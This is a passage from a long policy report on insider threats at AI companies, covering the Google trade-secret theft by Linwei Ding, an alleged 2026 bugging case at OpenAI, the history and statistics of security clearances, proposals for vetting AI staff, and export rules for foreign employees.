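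Gong had also applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programmes between about 2014 and 2022, and had written about contributing to China's military chips. Prosecutors lacked this kind of evidence from before the theft in their case against Ding. Gong was convicted only of theft and still received a long sentence, so prosecutors do not always need to prove spying to get a serious punishment.

### Which controls might have caught Ding

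Google already had many of the usual protections. It logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, ran software to prevent data leaks, and limited network access for staff travelling to China. Its contracts barred outside work that competed with its business. An alert was supposed to go off if someone's badge and login were used in different places.

| Measure | When it could have worked | Main weakness |
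|---|---|---|
| Blocking uploads to personal cloud accounts | 21 May 2022 | He could have used a USB drive or a camera |
| Counting each person's uploads over months | Probably summer 2022 | Honest staff also upload files |
| Checking for undeclared outside work | Perhaps spring 2023 | Most of the copying was over |
| Searching all his logs after the first alert | 8 December 2023 | The files had already left |
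| Reviewing his logs when he resigned | 26 December 2023 | The files had already left |

Blocking was the only one of these measures that could have stopped the first file. It is slightly awkward for Google because Ding used Google's own cloud service, so the company has to tell its corporate accounts from an employee's private one, but that is an ordinary technical problem. Gong used storage devices, and a determined thief who couldn't upload files would do the same, so USB drives need to be blocked too. RAND's third security level includes software that flags unusual behaviour and restrictions on USB drives.

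Counting uploads would have worked more slowly. A thousand files over 346 days is about three a day, which is easy to miss in a daily report. If he had uploaded at an even pace, an alarm set at 100 files to one private account would have gone off after about five weeks. But prosecutors described two main batches of trade secrets, one in 2022 and one in 2023, so the alarm might have gone off sooner or later than that.

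Checks on outside work would have been less useful than they sound. Ding's emails with Rongshu were private, and his investor meetings took place in China. Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was chief technology officer on 17 April 2023, the last day the charges cover. A search of company records might have turned up Zhisuan once it existed, but by then he had finished the main uploads. His five months in China were a weak clue, since China quarantined arrivals until January 2023 and long family visits were normal.

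Google's clearest missed chance was on 8 December. It had caught Ding uploading files, but it accepted a signed promise instead of searching its logs, which went back to the first upload. When it searched them on 29 December, it found the earlier uploads at about the same time as it learned of the presentation. Searching three weeks earlier would not have recovered the files, but it might have prevented the download to Ding's own computer, and the investigator might have noticed that Ding's badge was in California while he was in Beijing.

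Google could also have given Ding access to fewer documents. Prosecutors said that only staff whose jobs related to the trade secrets could open them, while the defence said that 160,000 people could open many of the files. Ding's job was mostly to make GPUs run efficiently, yet three of the seven categories of trade secrets concerned TPUs. He may have had good reasons to read some of those documents, but a need-to-know rule would have made someone ask whether he did.

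### Would a limit on changing jobs have mattered?

A limit on Ding's next job would have come too late to prevent the copying, which he began 19 months before he resigned. By the time he left, p, the chance that a departing person takes files, was already 1. The usual review of a departing employee's last 60 days would have found the December uploads but missed more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier, the last of them eight months before his final day.

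Ding's contract also already barred him from working for competitors while Google employed him, which California law allows. He broke that term for at least a year. A promise not to compete after leaving would have been even easier to break from Shanghai, where an American employer would struggle to enforce it.

The best argument for a restriction is that Ding stole for the sake of a new career, and a worldwide bar on that career might have removed the motive. But Chinese startups and their investors would have to respect the bar, which is hard to imagine. It would also restrict many engineers who steal nothing. Ding's lawyers said he was doing what Silicon Valley founders commonly do, planning a company while preparing to leave his job. He also copied 14,000 pages, which most engineers in that position do not do. Making it harder for him to leave in 2022 would mainly have kept him on Google's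 network for longer.

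## The recording device at OpenAI in 2026

When Ding took documents, his uploads left logs that Google could search afterwards. The next prominent case at a US AI company involves speech, which leaves no logs. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later, the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers.

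### The complaint

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. The criminal complaint, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), describes a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television's USB port. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

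The room had no camera. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that footage from nearby showed Alfozan close to the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, which, according to the FBI, filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Staff also opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

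Investigators say the engineer used his wife's AI chatbot account to work out how to plant the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The queries reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* cover recording continuously to a memory card, listening live through a browser, and encrypting the card. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to hide others. If the FBI is right about the chatbot, though, one engineer could build such a device without an intelligence agency's help.

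Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Because trying is enough, they do not have to prove that the recorder captured anything valuable or that he gave a recording to anyone. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

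The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The judge is Vince Chhabria, who set aside Ding's espionage convictions. When he fixed the date, he said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

### What prosecutors say he had

In October OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It has not withdrawn that statement, but prosecutors have since described more material. They say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also say his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations throughout September,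 and that many of these discuss what may be trade secrets (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released*). Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of American reporting, lists the subjects as customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government.

If OpenAI is right about when the recorder was placed in the executive room, it was there for only about two days, so recordings from earlier in September must have come from somewhere else. Alfozan may have attended some of those earlier meetings himself. Federal wiretap law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, but California generally requires everyone's consent. Recordings of meetings he attended could therefore break company rules and state law without adding much to the federal charge.

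### The Saudi connection

Prosecutors have said that Alfozan was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He also asked an internal AI tool about executives' visits to the country and which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing.

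He also had one-way tickets to Riyadh for himself, his wife and their baby son for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left without him. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for their original tickets and that, after the airline cancelled the flight, a Saudi military official booked them business-class seats. The defence says that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and intends to return.

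On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail after finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his whole bond. Tse asked whether it would do so even if the bond were $10 million, and said the offer looked like a blank cheque.

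Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse changed his mind and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors had replied that their investigation was not over. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan was to put up half the bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

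So far, the public evidence of Saudi ties suggests more strongly that he could leave the country than that he was spying for Saudi Arabia. A job offer from a rich investor and a relative who helps with flights are consistent with recruitment by a state, but also with a planned move home. The questions about executives' meetings with ministers are harder to explain innocently, though an engineer considering a job at a Saudi AI company might have wanted to know who was negotiating with it.

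### What a meeting room gives away

Discussions in the executive room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments, according to the complaint. Executives say which approaches are working and which expensive experiments have failed, and a rival can act on either, even though executives probably do not recite full training recipes. For a government negotiating with OpenAI, the company's commercial plans might be worth more than its methods.

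A recorder captures an entire conversation, including the parts a departing colleague would forget. At 8 KB a second, a plausible rate for compressed speech, an hour of audio takes up about 29 MB, so a 64 GB memory card would hold more than 2,200 hours. A thief can carry the card out in a pocket without using the company's network.

| What prosecutors describe | Would a cap on network speed help? | What might help |
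|---|---|---|
| Recorder behind the television | No | Locking, searching and filming the room |
| Recordings of other meetings | No | Leaving personal devices outside |
| Photographs of confidential files | No | Letting fewer people open the files |
| Uploads to Dropbox | Barely, as most documents are small | Blocking personal cloud accounts |

Compartmentalization also works less well against a bug than against an employee who talks too much, because executives hear from many compartments and a recorder in their room may collect information that no single engineer could. RAND's experts disagreed about shielded rooms, which block radio signals. Such rooms would stop someone from listening live, but not a device that records to a card. Cheaper measures, such as a lock and a camera, would have been more useful here.

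### What former staff had warned about

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to top managers and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

The five mainly complained that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could study projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it a little, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The five also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-hosting service. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

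OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme working. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. Both accounts can be true, because a company can guard its weights well and still leave many of its methods open to most of its engineers.

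OpenAI's conduct lends some support to the anonymous sources, though they may have old grievances. According to one of them, in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. That was before anyone found the recorder, so OpenAI had apparently already decided that it had a problem. Tighter control of the code would not have stopped someone from plugging a device into a television. But the internal AI tool that allegedly answered questions about executives' meetings illustrates the wide access that former staff complained about.

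### Counterintelligence hiring

Insider-threat hiring also began growing before the arrest. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, and both it and OpenAI more than doubled their counterintelligence hiring in 2026, according to a Revelio Labs count compiled by Reuters and reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 people for such work in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

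The counts include only hires, so they don't show how large the teams are or whether the teams catch anyone. The counts probably also depend on how Revelio classifies job titles.

Many of the recruits come from government. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Constantin (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. OpenAI's board also includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director.

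OpenAI now also separates private meeting rooms from public ones and sets different access rules for each. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents now need approval to visit the building where the company develops its most advanced AI.

Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there, and that states or competitors could pressure staff after they join. Better vetting could catch the false identities, but it would reveal little about pressure that starts later. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies should teach people to recognise manipulation and give colleagues a way to step in. He said an approach may begin with a business introduction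 or a drink, long before anyone asks for a secret.

### The argument over nationality

Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter from the start. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, described an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". One headline that week said the arrest had revived fears that US technology companies were hiring spies.

An earlier case gives those fears some basis. In 2019 the Department of Justice charged two former Twitter employees with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. One of them, a Saudi engineer named Ali Alzabarah, had looked up the private data of thousands of users. The day after Twitter confronted him, he flew to Saudi Arabia, where American prosecutors could not reach him. Nationality can therefore affect how easily a thief escapes, and a government can put pressure on relatives under its control.

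But the other Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, the one a jury convicted in 2022, was a US citizen. A rule against hiring Saudis would have missed him. It would also have missed the affair between Nvidia's chief executive, who lost his job over it in November 2026, and a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board does not believe company secrets were compromised, and China denies any espionage.

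The US Justice Department has already tried organising investigations around one country, through its China Initiative. It ended the programme in February 2022, after civil rights groups and academics complained that it treated scientists with Chinese ties as suspects. A month earlier, prosecutors had dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor accused of hiding links to China. Researchers who expect to be treated as suspects have a reason to work elsewhere.

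Nationality is also a poor guide to which staff to watch. Like the foreign contacts found in vetting, it would flag mostly honest people, and the company would still need other ways to find any spy who is American. Most US employers cannot lawfully reject an applicant for their national origin, although separate export rules restrict access to some technology by citizenship.

### What a background check could have shown

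According to the LinkedIn profile cited in *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (Kanchwala, 2026), Alfozan studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked at Meta. An ordinary background check verifies degrees and past jobs and looks for a criminal record, and nothing in the public reporting suggests that Alfozan's would have raised a concern. An applicant with a green card and years of work in the United States would normally pass too.

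The SL5 draft's more probing questionnaire covers foreign contacts. An honest answer might have disclosed a relative in the Saudi military, but many honest applicants from countries with large armed forces could report the same. It would have revealed the royal only if he and the royal already knew each other in July 2025, and the public record does not show when their contact began. Interviews with his references might well have raised no concerns, since three friends later guaranteed half a million dollars on his behalf.

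Repeated checks might have done better, depending on their timing. Under the SL5 draft's schedule, an ordinary employee hired in July 2025 would next be checked in January 2027, the month of the trial. Someone hired then with the most sensitive access would be checked in August 2026, just before the alleged recordings. An engineer with no right to enter the executive room would probably have been on the ordinary schedule.

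If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's systems held his questions about meeting rooms and calendars, and its cameras had filmed him near a room he was not allowed to use. That information would have been more useful than anything a questionnaire could have revealed. Many staff ask about rooms or walk past them, but far fewer do both repeatedly in the same month, so an alert that combined the two might have given security staff a reason to search the room before 30 September.

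## Security clearances, from the atomic bomb project to today

An ordinary background check would probably have found nothing wrong with Alfozan. The US government looks much more closely at the people it trusts with classified information, and several proposals for AI companies borrow its methods. For example, RAND's strictest level for protecting methods would limit the most sensitive ones to cleared staff. Officials made two serious mistakes in the clearance system's early years. They trusted a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, and they drove out one of the country's best rocket scientists.

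### How a clearance works

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a company doing classified work for one, sponsors them for a job that needs it. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how badly a leak could damage national security.

Applicants fill in a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about their homes and jobs over the past ten years, their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

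An adjudicator then applies 13 guidelines. Four concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Five concern things that could impair someone's judgment or expose them to blackmail: money, alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour and psychological conditions. The other four are personal conduct, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information and the use of information technology.

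Adjudicators are supposed to weigh the whole person, so a medical debt that someone is steadily repaying counts for much less than a gambling debt they hid. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. When the government denies a clearance to a contractor's employee, it has to give written reasons, and the employee can ask for a hearing. The courts offer little help beyond that, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

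Investigators used to repeat the process every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reviews, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Automated systems check criminal, financial and terrorism records throughout a person's career and alert security staff to events such as a new arrest. About 984,000 of the people enrolled, roughly a quarter, work for contractors, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers.

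A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but does not entitle them to any particular document. Whoever holds the document must also decide that the person needs it for their work, and the person must have signed a secrecy agreement.

The agreement lasts for life. People who have seen the most sensitive intelligence must also send the government anything they later write about it before they show it to a publisher, and officials have 30 working days to respond. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, skipped this step when he published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from it.

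### Waiting for a clearance, and moving with one

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations. ClearanceJobs reported its latest average times for contractors' staff in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
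| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Other official figures look better, partly because agencies used to report only the fastest 90 percent of cases. On that basis, the government-wide averages in late 2025 were 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* (2026). Contractors waited 156 and 227 days in the same quarter, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The government-wide figures include many military recruits, whose cases lower the averages. *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a December 2025 review by Congress's auditors, which found that 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate.

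About 80 percent of the people agencies vet start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. That figure includes jobs that need no clearance, and only about half of the agencies supplied data.

Someone who already has a clearance can change employers much faster. The government grants the clearance, so it remains valid when the person moves to another approved employer for work at the same or a lower level. Federal rules give agencies five business days to accept each other's decisions, unless new concerns have come up. Within the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), this took about two days in spring 2026. The old employer ends the person's access to its projects, and the new one decides what they need to see. After a gap of more than two years, people have usually needed a new investigation.

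Contractors told DCSA that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can still stop a transfer, and that they have no reliable way to learn when the agency will resolve it.

So a cleared engineer can leave one missile company and start at its competitor within about a week, while a senior Google DeepMind researcher in London may have to wait a year. The government can allow such moves because it controls the secrets and requires both companies to protect them. An AI company has no such assurance, because a rival that hires its researcher is one of the organisations it most wants to keep its secrets from.

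### Klaus Fuchs and the open seminars at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. He joined Britain's atomic bomb research in 1941, and within months he was passing secrets to Soviet intelligence. MI5, Britain's security service, had a report that he was a Communist, but officials gave it little weight because it came from a consul of Nazi Germany. Britain cleared him and made him a citizen in 1942.

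Fuchs went to the United States in December 1943 with a group of British scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted them, so the Americans did not investigate Fuchs themselves. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

Groves wanted people at Los Alamos to know only what their own jobs required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought the problems were too closely connected for that and let the scientific staff discuss the whole project at weekly colloquia. Groves saw the colloquia as a security risk but tolerated them, partly because they were good for morale. The physicist Edward Condon resigned as associate director in spring 1943, after about six weeks, calling the concern with security "morbidly depressing".

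Openness had practical benefits too. In summer 1944, measurements showed that a simple gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of the metal. The change was probably easier because many of the reassigned staff already knew about the problem. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, strict compartments meant that nobody had told workers a chain reaction was possible, and they were storing uranium in ways that could have started one. Los Alamos had to send the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger.

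Fuchs worked on implosion calculations. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier, Harry Gold, handwritten notes describing the plutonium bomb, including its materials and dimensions, and told him about the coming test. Strict compartments might have kept the test plans and some details of other groups' components from Fuchs, but they could not have kept him from knowing about implosion, because he needed that knowledge for his job.

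Theodore Hall, an American physicist, also spied at Los Alamos. He arrived in January 1944 at the age of 18 and offered information to the Soviets on a visit to New York that October. A check in January could hardly have detected a decision he seems to have made later in the year. Soviet scientists could compare the two men's reports, which made each more useful.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in August 1949. In 1951, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The Soviets still had to make the plutonium, much as someone who stole AI methods would still need chips.

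Vetting never caught Fuchs. MI5 reviewed his case several times and intercepted his mail for a while after the war, but found nothing. American codebreakers led investigators to him in 1949 by deciphering wartime Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years, of which he served nine.

### Qian Xuesen's five-year wait

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The government gave him a clearance in 1942 and sent him to Germany in 1945 to question rocket scientists. In June 1950, four months after Fuchs's arrest, FBI agents asked Qian whether he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, but the army withdrew his clearance.

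Qian could no longer do much of his work and decided to return to China. Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, thought he knew too much to be allowed to leave. Customs officers seized about 1,800 pounds of his papers, and immigration officers detained him for two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation as a former Communist but forbade him to leave. He lived under restrictions in the Los Angeles area until September 1955, when the United States released him during talks with China about Americans held there.

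In 1956 China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy, and ten years later it tested a missile with a nuclear warhead. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and engineers until 1960, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though more slowly. Kimball later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian's biographer, Iris Chang, found no solid evidence that he had been a Communist Party member in America.

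His work for China's military does not show that the FBI was right to suspect him, because the accusation was a large part of why he left. Withdrawing his clearance stopped him from learning new secrets, but he still knew the ones he had already learned. The wait that followed was five times as long as Google DeepMind's longest reported non-compete. It made his knowledge of particular American projects out of date but did not reduce his general ability. While he waited, he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), a textbook on automatic control, which is essential for guiding missiles.

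### Why a check flags mostly honest people

A stricter check might have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have flagged more people like Qian. In a laboratory with 5,000 staff, five of them spies, a check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would catch about four spies and wrongly flag about 250 other people.

- Spies flagged: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- Honest people flagged: 4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250

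Only four of the 254 people flagged are spies, or about one in 63, and the fifth spy passes.

Real tests can do worse. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, did a similar calculation for polygraph tests on 10,000 employees, including ten spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. If the test were made lenient enough to fail only about 40 people, it would miss eight of the spies.

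Repeating the check helps, but the effect depends on who takes it again. If the laboratory gives the 254 flagged people a second, independent check with the same accuracy, about three spies and 12 honest people fail both. Security staff can investigate 15 people thoroughly, but the second check has probably cleared one of the spies flagged by the first. If the laboratory instead checks everyone once a year for five years, it will almost certainly flag every spy at least once, along with about 1,130 honest people, or 23 percent of the honest staff.

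These figures assume that errors in one check are independent of errors in the others, which is optimistic. An honest researcher flagged for having a brother in the Chinese army is likely to be flagged again the next year, and Fuchs passed one review after another. Continuous vetting can at least catch changes, but investigators have to follow up the alerts. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The increase helped push DCSA's backlog from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000.

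Limiting access makes screening easier because fewer people need the strictest check. If only 200 of the 5,000 staff can reach the weights or a complete training recipe, the check wrongly flags about ten of them, and the company can spend days investigating each. If the spies were spread at random, this group would contain 0.2 of them on average, but spies seek out such jobs, so suppose that one gets in. The check has an 80 percent chance of flagging that person, and about one in 13 people flagged would be a spy.

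Most flags are wrong, so someone with authority has to be able to overrule them. In 1943 security officers objected to clearing Oppenheimer because of his Communist friends and relatives. Groves ordered them to clear him anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". The president of Caltech lobbied for Qian in 1950, but he did not have the authority to overrule the decision as Groves had.

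### Who would vet the staff of AI companies

The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts them no matter who develops them. No such law covers AI, so a company's training methods are ordinary trade secrets, and its staff need no clearance to work on them.

Other industries offer some guidance on how to enforce security in private companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, payment cards and contractors that do classified work. Drawing also on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, it concluded that a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements,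 a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards that companies care about.

Companies tend to do a poor job of checking themselves. The Defense Department once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that some contractors lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. An AI company that vets its own staff, as the SL5 draft proposes, would face a similar temptation to approve a brilliant candidate without enough scrutiny.

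Outside oversight can also fail. A programme that required chemical plants to screen people against a terrorism watchlist identified at least ten with suspected links, but its legal authority expired in 2023. The number of investigators enforcing health-privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose substantially. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to judge which regimes produce the best security, so their findings are more useful for getting companies to comply than for stopping spies.

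They describe three ways in which the government could help to vet AI staff:

| Approach | What the company receives | Foreign staff | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | A government decision, with continuous vetting | Excluded | Slow, and loses talent |
| Background investigation without a clearance | Findings on which it bases its own decision | Possibly included | Needs new legal powers |
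| Screening names against security databases | Pass or fail | Possibly included | Misses people with no record |

The background investigation without a clearance seems the best fit for the few people who can reach weights or complete training recipes. Investigators could search intelligence files that a private company cannot see, and the company could weigh the findings against what it knows about the person. A pass-or-fail answer would be cheaper, but most people who failed would be honest, and a company told only the result could not ask them for an explanation. Any of these schemes should give people written reasons and a hearing, as contractors' staff get now.

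Full clearances would also give the government power over who builds AI. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had defended the security of the 2020 election, and suspended those of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If AI researchers needed clearances for their daily work, an administration in a dispute with a company could halt much of its research. Staff might also hesitate to criticise the government.

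ClearanceJobs reports that some lawmakers used a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act to call for an AI security playbook that covers clearance decisions as well as the protection of model weights.

The main burden would be the wait. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, or about eight months. Over that length of time, better algorithms have on average halved the computing needed for a given result. A researcher paid $300,000 a year would cost about $200,000 in salary alone if they could do nothing useful while waiting, but in practice most could start on less sensitive work. Mitch and colleagues worry that AI staff would add to the government's backlog, but if five companies each put forward 500 people, they would add only 2,500 cases, less than 2 percent of the current backlog.

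Companies can adopt other parts of the clearance system without the government, and some already have need-to-know rules and secrecy agreements. A company could also review former employees' writing for secrets within a fixed time, but an outsider should settle disputes because the company has an interest in suppressing passages that embarrass it.

### The dispute over Chinese citizens at national laboratories

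The citizenship requirement is the hardest part of the clearance system to apply to AI companies. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, although in rare cases agencies can give a foreign specialist limited access, up to the Secret level. Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that international students earn 60 percent of American computer science doctorates at a February 2025 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*.

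The hearing concerned the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, where foreign scientists do a lot of unclassified research. On 13 January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the department to bar Chinese citizens from all of them, to protect the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses the laboratories to speed up American AI. According to their letter, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office as *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), about 3,200 Chinese nationals were approved for access to laboratory sites, information or technology in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents.

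The senators argued that vetting was not enough because the department's counterintelligence office could not keep up with the number of people to vet, because China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and because it can force even researchers without such links to hand over what they have learned. Hiring more investigators would address the first problem. Hidden links are a problem for any check, including checks on American citizens. Coercion is the best argument for a ban, because an investigator cannot detect pressure that has not started yet, and many of these researchers have relatives within the Chinese government's reach.

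The evidence of harm is less specific. MeriTalk cites a private intelligence report that found that 162 researchers who had worked at Los Alamos moved to Chinese institutions between 1987 and 2021, about five a year. Senator Mike Lee told the hearing that former laboratory researchers were helping China build hypersonic missiles and submarines. But taking general skills home is usually legal, and it is closer to what Qian did than to what Fuchs did.

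Congress had already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, starting in April 2025. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary of energy, urged the senators at the hearing to extend the ban to every laboratory. Geraldine Richmond, who had held a similar post under President Biden, warned that nearly 1,000 people would lose their jobs under the existing ban and that America's adversaries might hire them, MeriTalk reported.

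Heinrich reminded the committee that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who were vital to the Manhattan Project, came from enemy countries. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. A nationality ban would have excluded him but admitted Fuchs, who was British by the time he reached Los Alamos, and Hall, who was born in New York. Supporters of a ban could fairly reply that Fermi had brought his wife and children with him, so Mussolini could not use them to pressure him.

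Cotton and Lee want to put the ban into law through the GATE Act, which they introduced in March 2025. A House version bars nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The energy secretary could make exceptions where the benefits outweighed the risks, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days. The Senate bill exempts permanent residents, according to PolicySoup's *S. 929 (119th) Bill Overview*. That would spare many long-serving scientists, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about coercion, since a green card does not protect a researcher's relatives in China.

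In June 2026 the bill's sponsors said that committee Democrats were blocking it. The same month, Cotton and Lee wrote to the department again, giving figures for the 2025 fiscal year of about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs (Senator Mike Lee's office, 2026). The visits and assignments total 3,200, the same as the total the senators had given for the year before.

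An AI company that copied the ban would probably lose people who are central to its research. It could instead leave most work open to all staff and apply the deeper investigation to the small group with access to weights or complete recipes, regardless of citizenship. Anyone in that group whose family comes under pressure also needs a safe way to report it. A researcher who expects to lose their job for reporting that Chinese officials have visited their parents has a strong reason to keep quiet.

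## Export rules for foreign staff and the 2026 order to Anthropic

A company that vets staff by their access rather than their nationality must still follow US export law, under which nationality matters a great deal. Until 2026, the law affected chip and aircraft makers far more than companies that train language models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used it to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

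### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. An export under these rules need not cross a border. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip-making process to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, or lets the colleague read about it on a screen or in a notebook, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. If the company would need a licence to send the process to India, it needs one before the engineer shares it.

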